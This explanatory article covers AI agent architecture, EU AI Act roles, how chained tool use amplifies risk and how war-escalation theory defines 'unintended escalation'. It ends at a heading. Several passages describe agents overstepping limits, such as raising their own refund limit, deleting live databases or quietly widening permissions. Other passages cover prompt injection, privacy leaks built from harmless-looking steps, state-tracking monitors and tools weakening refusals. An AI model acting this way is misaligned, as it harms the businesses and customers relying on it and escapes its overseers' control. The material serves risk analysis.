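# Unintended escalation and risk amplification in AI agents, and the lack of explicit rules for agents

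## How an agent is built on a base model and how European law divides the two

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions, with little human involvement between actions. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write and test software, and pay invoices. The great majority run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The model by itself only produces text, but an agent can also send emails, change database records or move money.

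Here, "base model" means the large general-purpose model an agent runs on, after all its training. Many researchers use the phrase more narrowly, for a model that has only gone through pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word. Hardly anyone builds a working agent on such a model. Companies use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, turn down some requests and use tools.

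### A refund, step by step

Two guides for engineers from leading developers of language models, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* and Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, use refunds as an example. Suppose an online kitchenware shop lets an agent handle complaints, and a customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants a refund.

The agent's goal comes partly from the shop's standing instructions, which tell it to settle complaints in line with the refund policy, and partly from the customer's message. The base model reads both and plans to find the order, check the policy and pay the refund. It first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to look up the orders under the customer's email address. The model cannot look anything up itself, so the software around it recognises the request, queries the shop's database and adds the result to the text that the model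 reads next.

The first lookup shows two kettles bought in the same week. The plan no longer fits, so the model messages the customer to check which one she means, and she replies with a photograph. A second lookup shows that the parcel arrived 40 days ago. The shop accepts returns for only 30 days, but its policy makes an exception for damaged goods, so the model requests a refund of €45. The payment service returns an error because the customer paid €20 of the price with a gift card. The model revises the plan again and requests two refunds, one to the gift card and one to the bank card. Both go through, and the model sends the customer a confirmation.

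That last message contains no request for a tool, so the loop ends. OpenAI lists this as one of the usual exit conditions, along with errors and a maximum number of turns. Anthropic describes agents as typically just "LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". An action chain is a series of tool uses, like the one above, in which each step depends on the results of earlier ones.

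Nobody at the shop wrote down in advance what to do about a cracked kettle, a twin order and a gift card. The shop could have automated refunds without an agent, using a program that finds the order, compares the dates and then pays or refuses, perhaps with a language model to read the complaint. Anthropic calls that a workflow because the steps follow a path fixed in code. In an agent, the model directs the steps. OpenAI also reserves the word "agent" for applications in which the model controls how the task proceeds, which excludes an ordinary chatbot that explains the refund policy.

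### What the scaffold adds and what the model brings

The software around the base model is the scaffold, also commonly called the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) includes in the harness both the software and the settings through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and has effects outside itself. It treats the environment, the world in which the task takes place, as separate. For the refund agent, the environment includes the order database, the payment service and the customer.

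A language model keeps no record of its own between calls, so much of an agent's apparent continuity comes from the scaffold. On each pass through the loop, the scaffold gives the model the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. If the customer returns a week later and the agent continues from where it stopped, the scaffold has stored notes and added them to the model's input.

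The scaffold also determines which tools the model can call. OpenAI separates tools that fetch data, such as the order lookup, from tools that act, such as the refund. Another agent can also serve as a tool. The guide advises builders to rate every tool as low, medium or high risk, depending on whether it only reads or also changes things, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money it can move. The order lookup would rate low, and the refund much higher. The scaffold can then pause for a check before a risky call.

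An agent's limits can be set in its instructions or in its tools. Anthropic's *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* recommends putting safety and legal rules in the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before any conversation. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* gives the example of an expense-claims agent instructed to flag anything over $100. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it. If the shop instead has the refund tool reject any amount above €100, the limit holds whatever the model writes. Two refund agents with the same model and policy can therefore differ a lot in how much a mistake could cost.

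The base model gives the agent the ability to read the complaint and the photograph, recognize that the exception for damaged goods applies, and connect a payment error with a gift card. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* says the model "interprets instructions, plans steps, and decides what to do next". Anthropic also attributes an agent's core capabilities to the model, and adds that without tools its own model could read a receipt but not file it.

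An agent's performance depends on its scaffold as well as its model. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with file names once the agent had moved to another folder, because a tool it used accepted names relative to the current location. They kept the same model but changed the tool to require the full path, and Anthropic reports that the model then used it flawlessly. The engineers therefore treat a test of an agent as a test of model and scaffold together, as Anthropic explains in its advice on evaluations. A good result for the model alone does not show how it will do with a refund tool and a live payment account.

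### Two regulated objects

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, splits the agent along roughly this line. The split is partly historical. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the Act was first proposed in April 2021 and that lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models only later in the negotiations. The older part of the Act covers AI systems, sorted largely by use, and the newer part covers the models underneath. Both apply to companies that sell into the EU, wherever they are based.

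*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems or applications. The base models of most agents meet the second definition. The agent as a whole, including its scaffold, is a system. The European Commission takes the same view in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, which describes an agent as typically a system that contains at least one general-purpose model.

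So one refund agent can fall under two sets of rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent running on another company's model creates two things that the law regulates separately, and that the duties for each may fall on a different firm. *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025) makes the same division in engineering terms, describing agents as general-purpose models with scaffolding on top.

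The line between model and system is less clear than this suggests. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of "AI model" but does not define "AI model" itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that terms from earlier machine learning fit today's language models poorly, while laws such as the AI Act place different duties on model providers and system providers. Commercial practice blurs the line further, because a company that supplies the model may also supply much of the scaffold. OpenAI, for example, offers builders a software kit that runs the loop and includes a web search tool.

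### Who is who in the refund case

The AI Act assigns duties by role. Article 3 defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then releases it or puts it to use under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

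Suppose one company trains the base model and sells access to it. A second company builds the refund agent on that model, writes the scaffold and sells the product to retailers. The kitchen shop subscribes, connects the agent to its order database and payment account, and starts using it.

- The first company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model.
- The second is the provider of an AI system. Because it builds on a model, the Act also calls it a downstream provider.
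- The shop is the deployer.

The customer with the cracked kettle has none of these roles, although she is the one the agent deals with.

The model company knows how it trained and tested the model, but not that somebody has since connected it to a refund tool. The shop knows its customers and payment limits, but very little about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a model's provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model is used with a particular scaffold and tools in a particular setting.

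One company can also hold more than one role. A shop that builds its own agent on another company's model and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer of the system. A model company that sells a finished refund agent is the provider of both model and system. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, it also has sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider. When the three companies are unrelated, as here, the AI Office supervises the model, while national authorities normally supervise the agent and the shop.

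### Systemic risk and high-risk systems

In European law, the term "systemic risk" applies to models. Article 3 defines it as a risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, affects the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. According to Nannini and colleagues, a model is classified as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps) or if the Commission designates it. Its provider then has extra duties to assess and reduce such risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 sets out these duties in detail.

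The Act's "high-risk" label applies to systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws already regulate, or its provider can intend it for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. High-risk systems must meet the Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems. Under the July 2026 amendment, these requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

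Neither label implies the other. The refund agent may well run on a model with systemic risk and still not be a high-risk system, because processing refunds is not among the listed uses. An agent that screens job applications would be high-risk even on a modest model. In their survey of common agent types, Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents that process refunds under the Act's transparency rules, which have been in force since August 2026 and entitle people to know that they are dealing with an AI. Data-protection law also applies to them.

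A change of use can change who counts as the provider. Suppose the shop starts using its refund agent to decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Nannini and colleagues list creditworthiness assessments among the high-risk uses. By repurposing the agent, the shop would become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties, even if the model and most of the scaffold stayed the same. Under the 2026 amendment, the company that built the agent would have to help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

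### The two questions

Article 3 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a base model carries some risk even when it only answers a person. If the model misreads the refund policy in a chat window, a customer reads a wrong sentence, but if it makes the same mistake inside the refund agent's loop, money may leave the shop's account, and the model plans its next step from there. This raises the question of what acting in chains adds to the risk the model already had. It also raises a legal question, which is whether the rules for models and systems address that added risk specifically or cover it only to the extent that an agent is a system with a model inside.

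## How chained actions enlarge the risks of a model

Risk amplification is the increase in the likelihood or severity of harm when a model acts through an agent instead of only answering a person, who then decides what to do. The comparison should use the same task as well as the same model, since an agent that pays refunds will always look more dangerous than a chatbot that suggests recipes.

The fair comparison for an agent at the kitchenware shop is an employee who pastes each complaint into a chat window, reads the model's advice and then pays or refuses. Suppose the model wrongly recommends a refund for one complaint in 1,000, and the employee catches four out of five of those mistakes. The shop then pays a wrong refund for 0.02% of complaints. An agent that uses the same model and pays without any check does so for 0.1% of complaints, five times as often.

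In this example, the added risk comes entirely from mistakes that the employee would have caught. If she approves everything without reading it, the agent adds no risk. An agent can even reduce risk, because a refund tool that rejects any amount above €100 will stop a €4,000 error that a tired employee might approve. How much an agent amplifies risk therefore depends on its scaffold and on how carefully a person made the decisions it now makes.

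In the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the risks they list also exist in chatbots, but that agents make them substantially more severe and more likely to cascade. One of their examples is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email. A chatbot that follows these instructions may write something misleading, while an agent may run the attacker's code or send out private data.

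### From a wrong sentence to a wrong payment

The employee can ignore a wrong recommendation in the chat window, but the scaffold carries out a wrong request. In *From Thinker to Society*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the same change with hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes produce with confidence. A hallucination that would misinform the user in a chat becomes a wrong operation when the model has tools, such as an unauthorised transfer.

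This matters more as more agents get tools that change things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers made public between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. The tools come from 19,388 servers, the small programs that developers bundle them into. A language model sorted the tools into three types: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email.

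Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, though they make up only 36% of published tools. Among tools from registered companies, their download share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. An agent with a browser can do nearly anything a person can do on a website, whereas one with only a refund tool can only pay refunds. Stein also found that the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

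These figures are an imperfect measure of what agents do, because a developer may install a tool and never run it. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers and assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. Nine out of ten downloads were of servers for software development and other IT work. Most action tools support medium-stakes jobs, such as systems administration, although finance has more high-stakes tools than the general pattern would suggest. The study does not measure harm, but it shows that a growing share of the tools developers install for agents can turn a bad output into an effect outside the model.

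### Harmless steps with a harmful result

An agent can also do damage without taking any step that looks wrong. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some emails that contain personal details, saves the results to a working file and sends the summary through an outside email service. The message includes the raw customer data. A reviewer who looked at each action separately would probably have approved them all.

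*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives a stricter definition of this pattern for privacy. A harm is compositional if each step is lawful by itself, every step was necessary for the harm, and the end result breaks the rules of the setting the information came from. A reviewer would therefore be right to approve each step. The paper separates compositional harm from cumulative risk, where each step adds some visible danger that a reviewer could object to.

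The distinction affects which safeguards work. Rating tools by risk and pausing before the dangerous ones, as OpenAI advises, works for a large refund. It helps much less when the refund agent looks up an order, a low-risk action, and then sends a customer a routine message that contains another customer's address. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a set of tests for office agents, includes a case in which the final action is to send a summary. Whether that is safe depends on what the agent gathered earlier and who will receive it, so a check of the last action alone may miss the problem.

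*SEAM* (2026) builds tasks around this difficulty for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The instruction and each page the agent sees are harmless on their own. A fact about a person, a fact about an object and the rule that connects them are on three different pages, as if one page listed a guest's allergy, another the ingredients of a dish, and a third the rule against serving guests food they are allergic to. The shortest route takes 10 to 12 steps across two applications, and only the final confirmation, which is irreversible, causes the damage. Each task also has a twin in which one fact is different and the same confirmation is safe, so an agent that refuses everything would fail the twins.

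To see how often harmless-looking steps add up to a violation, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran 40 tasks several times each with one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models in a simulated workplace. The 357 runs averaged about eight steps. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful type of tool it had used, and whether its actions were reversible. They then used fixed rules to convert these records into one of five levels, from "safe" to "violated". In research and communication tasks, every run ended in a violation, and an agent that had reached even the "mild" level had an 85% chance of a violation within five more steps. In system administration and debugging tasks, only 3% to 4% of runs ended in a violation.

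The 100% figure depends heavily on how violations were scored. The rules could check only which tools the agent called, not what it wrote, so an agent that read private records and then emailed a summary with the private details properly removed could still count as a violator. The contrast between task types is more informative, and suggests that the danger arises when a task combines private data with a channel to the outside, as correspondence does almost by definition.

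In the same experiment, a language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 53% of the violating runs, while a monitor that tracked the accumulated state caught 95% with fewer false alarms. The monitor had an advantage because it used largely the same rules that defined a violation.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Long chains carry more risk even if each step is very safe. Let p be the chance that a step is harmful. The chance that it is harmless is 1 − p, and if the steps are independent of each other, the chance that n steps in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one harmful act is therefore

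1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If p is 0.1%, an illustrative value, this gives a probability of 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. The refund agent takes roughly ten steps per complaint, so it reaches 1,000 steps after about 100 complaints.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in reverse to calculate how long a task a model can complete without a mistake. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about 693 steps. At 0.05%, it takes twice as many. Small gains in reliability therefore let models complete much longer tasks, which partly explains why companies now trust agents with them. The paper openly assumes, for this calculation only, that the error rate is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects itself. Its own experiments contradict the first assumption.

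The formula can overstate the risk when steps are not independent. Suppose the average risk per step is still 0.1%, but one task in ten carries all of it, with a 1% chance of harm at each step. The chance of harm in a randomly chosen task is then 6.3% over 100 steps and 10% over 1,000 steps. The formula gives 63% for 1,000 steps, but the actual chance cannot exceed 10%, because nine in ten tasks carry no risk however long they are.

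The nonprofit METR tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long each task would take a person. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR's results fit a constant failure rate per minute of human time, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on one task would then succeed 64% of the time on a task twice as long. Ord later withdrew the suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis appeared to show that the failure rate falls during a task.

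Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that average failure rates across tasks cannot show whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, so the tasks still running later are mostly easy. The average failure rate then appears to fall even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. Researchers can learn more by running the same task repeatedly or by checking the agent at a fixed point along the way.

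In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao compared accuracy on the same first steps when the model had to do only those steps and when it had to do twice as many. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer task in every experiment. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the model had to read. The error rate of a step, p, therefore depends partly on the task around it, and tests on short tasks may underestimate p for longer ones.

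These studies measure failed tasks, most of which harm nobody. An agent can also cause harm while completing its task, as the one that emailed customer data did. The compounding formula is best used to show how quickly small probabilities grow. Forecasting harm would require measuring how often the agent in question acts harmfully.

### When one step changes the odds of the next

Steps can also depend on each other in ways that raise the overall risk. Suppose the agent starts in an ordinary state, where the chance of a harmful act is 0.1% per step. At each step it also has a 1% chance of entering a risky state, where the chance of a harmful act is 5% per step, and it never leaves that state. For the refund agent, the risky state might begin when it saves a note that wrongly marks a customer as verified.

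After 100 steps, the agent has a 33% chance of still being in the ordinary state without having done harm, an 8% chance of being in the risky state without having done harm, and a 59% chance of having done harm. If it had always stayed in the ordinary state, the chance of harm would have been 9.5%. These numbers are illustrative, like the earlier ones, but they show that a test of an agent's first few steps could find almost nothing wrong.

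A 2025 workshop paper, *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, studies this kind of loop using a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of repeated choices. At each step, the agent picks an action, and that action and the system's current state together determine the probabilities for the next state. The paper's hypothesis is that an agent's actions can move the system into risky states, which can make further risky actions more likely. In the example above, the 1% chance of slipping represents the first effect, and the jump from 0.1% to 5% represents the second.

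The researchers tested the hypothesis on current agents in an experiment inspired by traffic monitoring, and the amplification occurred. They conclude that safety tests must account for an agent's state. One constructed setting is enough to show that the loop is possible, but it gives no reason to think that 1% and 5% are realistic for an agent that handles refunds.

Sinha and colleagues show that a model can get into a worse state by reading its own mistakes. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals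 was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100, and this was also true of larger models.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did not show this effect. Many agents now run on such models, so it may matter less than it did. Other errors can still carry over. If the refund agent has saved the wrong order number in its notes, even a model that reasons perfectly will start its next step from a false premise.

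The loop can also help, because each result gives the agent a chance to detect a mistake. The refund agent changed its plan when the payment service returned an error, whereas a chatbot that had given the same bad advice would not have received that error. If an agent in the risky state has a one-in-five chance per step of returning to the ordinary one, its risk over 100 steps drops from 59% to about 25%, which is still well above 9.5%.

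| Illustrative assumption | Harm within 100 steps | Harm within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per step, independent | 9.5% | 63% |
| Same average, all of it in one task out of ten | 6.3% | 10% |
| Risky state with no way back | 59% | over 99.9% |
| Risky state with a one-in-five chance per step of leaving it | 25% | 95% |

It is less clear how well agents correct themselves in practice. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. That finding may not apply to agents, because a payment service reports an error at once, while a person chatting may not. But an agent can change a plan much more easily than it can undo an action. When Dhodapkar and Pishori modelled their runs, they treated the "violated" level as permanent, reasoning that nobody can unsend an email.

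### Speed and irreversibility

Suppose the shop changes its returns policy and the model misreads the new text. An employee using the model through a chat window handles ten refunds an hour, while the agent handles 1,000. In both cases, someone notices the problem after two hours. At €45 a refund, the employee has wrongly paid out up to €900 and the agent up to €90,000, entirely because the agent works faster.

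The severity of the error then depends on whether the shop can recover the money. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists irreversible chains of tool use among the characteristic failures of agents. It also describes deferred hazards, which arise because agents plan over many steps and keep a memory. A false or malicious note that enters the memory today may do nothing until the agent uses it next month, and a filter that checks only new messages will not catch it then. Stein points out that agents have already deleted live databases, and that they could do so only because they had tools for irreversible actions.

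Speed and irreversibility each make the other more dangerous. If every refund takes a day to leave the account, a fast agent is not much more dangerous than a slow one. An irreversible action is also less risky when a person takes a week to prepare it, because a colleague has time to question it. When an agent can act quickly and irreversibly, people have little chance to make the corrections that a long chain of actions otherwise allows. Builders can restore some of that chance with delays, spending limits and approval steps, but they lose some of the speed they wanted from the agent.

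### One model under many agents

The arithmetic so far concerns one agent, but many companies build on the same few models, and a flaw in a model affects every agent that runs on it. Suppose that 1,000 shops use refund agents and that an unusually worded complaint has a one-in-1,000 chance of tricking each agent. If the agents fail independently, there is a 63% chance that the complaint works somewhere, usually in one or two shops. If they all run on one model and fail together, there is a 0.1% chance that it works in all 1,000 shops, and otherwise it works in none. The average number of losses is the same, but with a shared model, a person who finds a complaint that works can reuse it everywhere, and a bank or insurer that could easily absorb one loss may struggle with a thousand on the same day.

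One copy of a model is a weak check on another because copies tend to make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), groups of agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The errors of agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By the usual formula for correlated errors, ten such agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent.

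Using different models helps less than one might hope. In the same study, agents on different models had an error correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, and that the overlap is greater among models from the same company and among larger models. For this reason, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers can overstate how diverse a set of models is.

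All three studies are about wrong answers, so they leave open whether agents make the same harmful tool calls together. That also depends on the scaffolds, since the same flawed request may go through in a shop without a refund limit and fail in one with a limit. Stein takes the danger of simultaneous failures in finance or infrastructure seriously but calls such structural risks mostly theoretical so far. A shared model also has an advantage, because one fix by its provider can reach every agent that runs on it. The effects are harder to predict when agents also react to each other, and *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether incidents shrink or grow as they spread between agents.

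### Does the agent create the risk or expose it?

A sceptic can object that much of this risk is already in the model. A model that pays a wrong refund would also have recommended it, and a model that will help with fraud is a problem in any setting. On this view, using the model as an agent only exposes an existing flaw, and the remedy is a better model.

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* reports that models often answer yes when asked whether a command that erases an entire computer is dangerous, yet may run such commands when they act as agents. A test made up only of questions would record the safe answers and miss the dangerous actions.

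Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured this gap by giving the same model matching requests with and without tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave the models tools for tasks such as making wire transfers or changing a student's grade. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those where the model left out a required approval. In chat, the five open models refused 44% to 76% of the harmful requests. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once it had tools.

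These minimal agents had no memory or planning software, so the result concerns the presence of tools more than long chains of actions. The prompts with tools also named the tools, which may have pushed the models towards using them. A model can also score low because it rarely acts. Command R, the model with the 10% figure, called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. *Mind the GAP* (2026), an earlier study with a similar design, had the same problem. Claude made no tool call in 74% of its runs under neutral instructions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek.

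*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools still detect that a request is harmful but refuse it less reliably. Much of this change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, attributes part of the problem to repeated tool use. As tool results accumulate, the original harmful request becomes a smaller part of the model's input. Repeating the request before the model's final answer restored some of the refusals.

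The harmful ability comes from the model, but the same model is less likely to refrain from using it in an agent than in a chat. Risk amplification compares outcomes, so it includes the resulting harm whether we describe the agent as creating the risk or exposing it. The distinction matters more when choosing a fix. Gupta and colleagues found that adding safety reminders to the instructions cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

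The largest experiment of this kind, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), gives the sceptic more support. Gringras ran six leading models on four safety tests, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. Two scaffolds, a loop that alternates reasoning with actions and a team of several agents, changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered the score by 7.3 points, largely because the copies often did not receive the answer options. The choice of test explained about 33 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold.

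This is good evidence against the idea that any scaffold makes a model less safe. However, the tests only scored models' answers for bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals. They leave out most of what this section has described, such as a payment that goes through or an email that combines two harmless facts. The average effects were also small, but models differed widely. On the flattery test, the scaffold that splits questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each combination of model and scaffold needs its own safety test.

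## What counts as unintended escalation

"Unintended escalation" has no settled definition in law or computer science. The AI Act does not define it, and people who work on agents use "escalation" for several different things. The word is unsettled even in the study of war, where the idea has its longest history. Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) complain in *What Is Escalation?* that theories of conflict have mainly added to the confusion about whether a leader's next move will settle a crisis or make it worse.

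Unintended escalation here means that an agent's actions become more severe, more far-reaching or harder to reverse than the people who built it, set it up or ran it intended.

### Growth, and whose intentions count

Severity is how much harm an action can do, reach is how many people, accounts or systems it touches, and irreversibility is how hard it is to undo. Growth in any one of them counts as escalation. If the refund agent at the kitchenware shop goes from writing to one customer to writing to all of them, its reach has grown, even if the message is polite. If it first archives old orders and later erases them, its actions have become harder to reverse.

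Growth means that a later action goes further than the earlier ones that led to it, within a single run (one continuous piece of work by the agent). If an agent misreads the returns policy and pays 1,000 wrong refunds of €45, the shop may lose a lot of money, but this isn't growth, because the last refund is no bigger than the first and the shop asked the agent to deal with all those customers.

People often want an agent to escalate to some extent. The shop may tell the agent to offer a voucher first, then a partial refund and then a full one. The escalation is unintended only if the agent goes beyond a full refund, for instance by promising the customer compensation for a ruined dinner party.

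An escalation is unintended if the people involved didn't intend it, even if the agent planned the step, gave its reasons and carried it out as planned. The definition doesn't depend on whether a language model can have intentions in the full human sense. A harder problem is that the people involved may have intended different things. Suppose the company that built the agent allows refunds of up to €500, but the shop tells it to stop at €100. A €300 refund is within the builder's limit but over the shop's. The shop's intention should decide whether that refund counts as unintended, because it is the shop's money.

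### Three kinds of escalation in war

In *The Concept of Escalation*, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1970) describes a typical case of escalation as a limited conflict that either side could win by trying harder, as long as the other did not respond in kind. Each side holds back mainly because it fears that the other will react or overreact, and much less because of the burden of the extra effort.

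Kahn's book *On Escalation* (1965) set out a ladder of 44 rungs, from diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations up to all-out nuclear war. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn calls the ladder a "methodological device" for listing a strategist's options and insists that no path up it is inevitable. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon* connects this view with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the world survived. Two years before the crisis, Kahn had written as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable.

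RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds are subjective. By RAND's account, the first firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more damage than any later air raid, yet both American and Japanese leaders saw the atomic bomb on Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. The study compares escalation to crossing a treacherous mountainside, with the worst outcome at the bottom. It rejects the image of a ladder because "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing takes deliberate effort, while wars often get worse without anyone choosing that.

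Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Escalation*, a newer RAND study, keep this definition. Both studies separate deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation:

- In deliberate escalation, leaders know that an action crosses a threshold and choose it anyway. Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War to break the deadlock in the trenches.
- In inadvertent escalation, leaders choose the action but do not realise that the other side will see it as an escalation. In 1950, United Nations forces pushed north through Korea, and China, which found this unacceptably threatening, entered the war.
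- In accidental escalation, the leaders did not choose the action at all. In August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

The political scientist Barry Posen did the best-known work on inadvertent escalation. Posen (1982), in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, warned that a conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions they "neither intend nor wish to make". For example, if NATO attacked Soviet radars and missile submarines for ordinary military reasons, Moscow might use its nuclear weapons for fear that it would soon be unable to answer a nuclear strike. Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, treats this danger as one that naturally accompanies conventional fighting and can arise without a "mindless accident" or a preference for nuclear war.

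### What carries over to software

RAND also calls escalation accidental when soldiers deliberately do something their leaders never intended, either because they misunderstood their orders or because they ignored them. This less obvious form of accidental escalation is the closest match for AI agents, which can also misread or override their instructions.

| Kind | What the people in charge meant | Example with the refund agent | RAND's main remedy | Unintended escalation? |
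|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | The stronger action, knowing that it was stronger | The shop tells the agent to follow up a reminder with a threat of court action | Deterrence | No |
| Inadvertent | The action, but not what it would set off | The owner lets the agent send one customer's complaint to "all contacts", forgetting that the list includes journalists | Clear thresholds, worked out in advance | Yes |
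| Accidental | Something else | The agent raises its own refund limit in order to finish a task | Clear rules, training and firm control of those who act | Yes, if its actions have grown |

Posen's argument also applies to AI agents. An agent doing ordinary work, with no harmful goal, can come under pressure to use stronger tools when weaker ones fail.

Kahn's ladder may suit software better than war. Mazarr and colleagues point out that rival states may not see the same rungs or put them in the same order. Computer permissions often have a fixed order, from reading a file to changing it, or from accessing one folder to accessing the whole machine. An agent can deliberately climb these rungs one at a time without its owner knowing.

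Severity and reach correspond roughly to vertical and horizontal escalation, strategists' terms for a war becoming more intense and spreading to new places. The RAND study gives irreversibility as one reason wars tend to grow, though not as one of its dimensions of escalation. A country cannot undo its first use of a new weapon, and de-escalation hardly ever happens by accident.

The biggest difference from Kahn's account is that most agents have no opponent. A payment service that rejects a request does not retaliate, so the fear of retaliation that restrains states is missing. Restraint has to come from the model's training, from limits in the scaffold or from a person. The situation comes closer to Kahn's only when agents oppose each other.

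The thresholds that matter for an agent are those of the people it works for, who may never have stated them. RAND notes that leaders often cannot know how they would respond to an attack until it happens. Similarly, a shop owner who has never imagined her refund agent contacting a newspaper will have no rule against it.

The MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt that states often start wars by accident, but it offers little reassurance about agents, because an agent with the right tools does not need anyone's authorisation for each new step.

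### Neighbouring ideas

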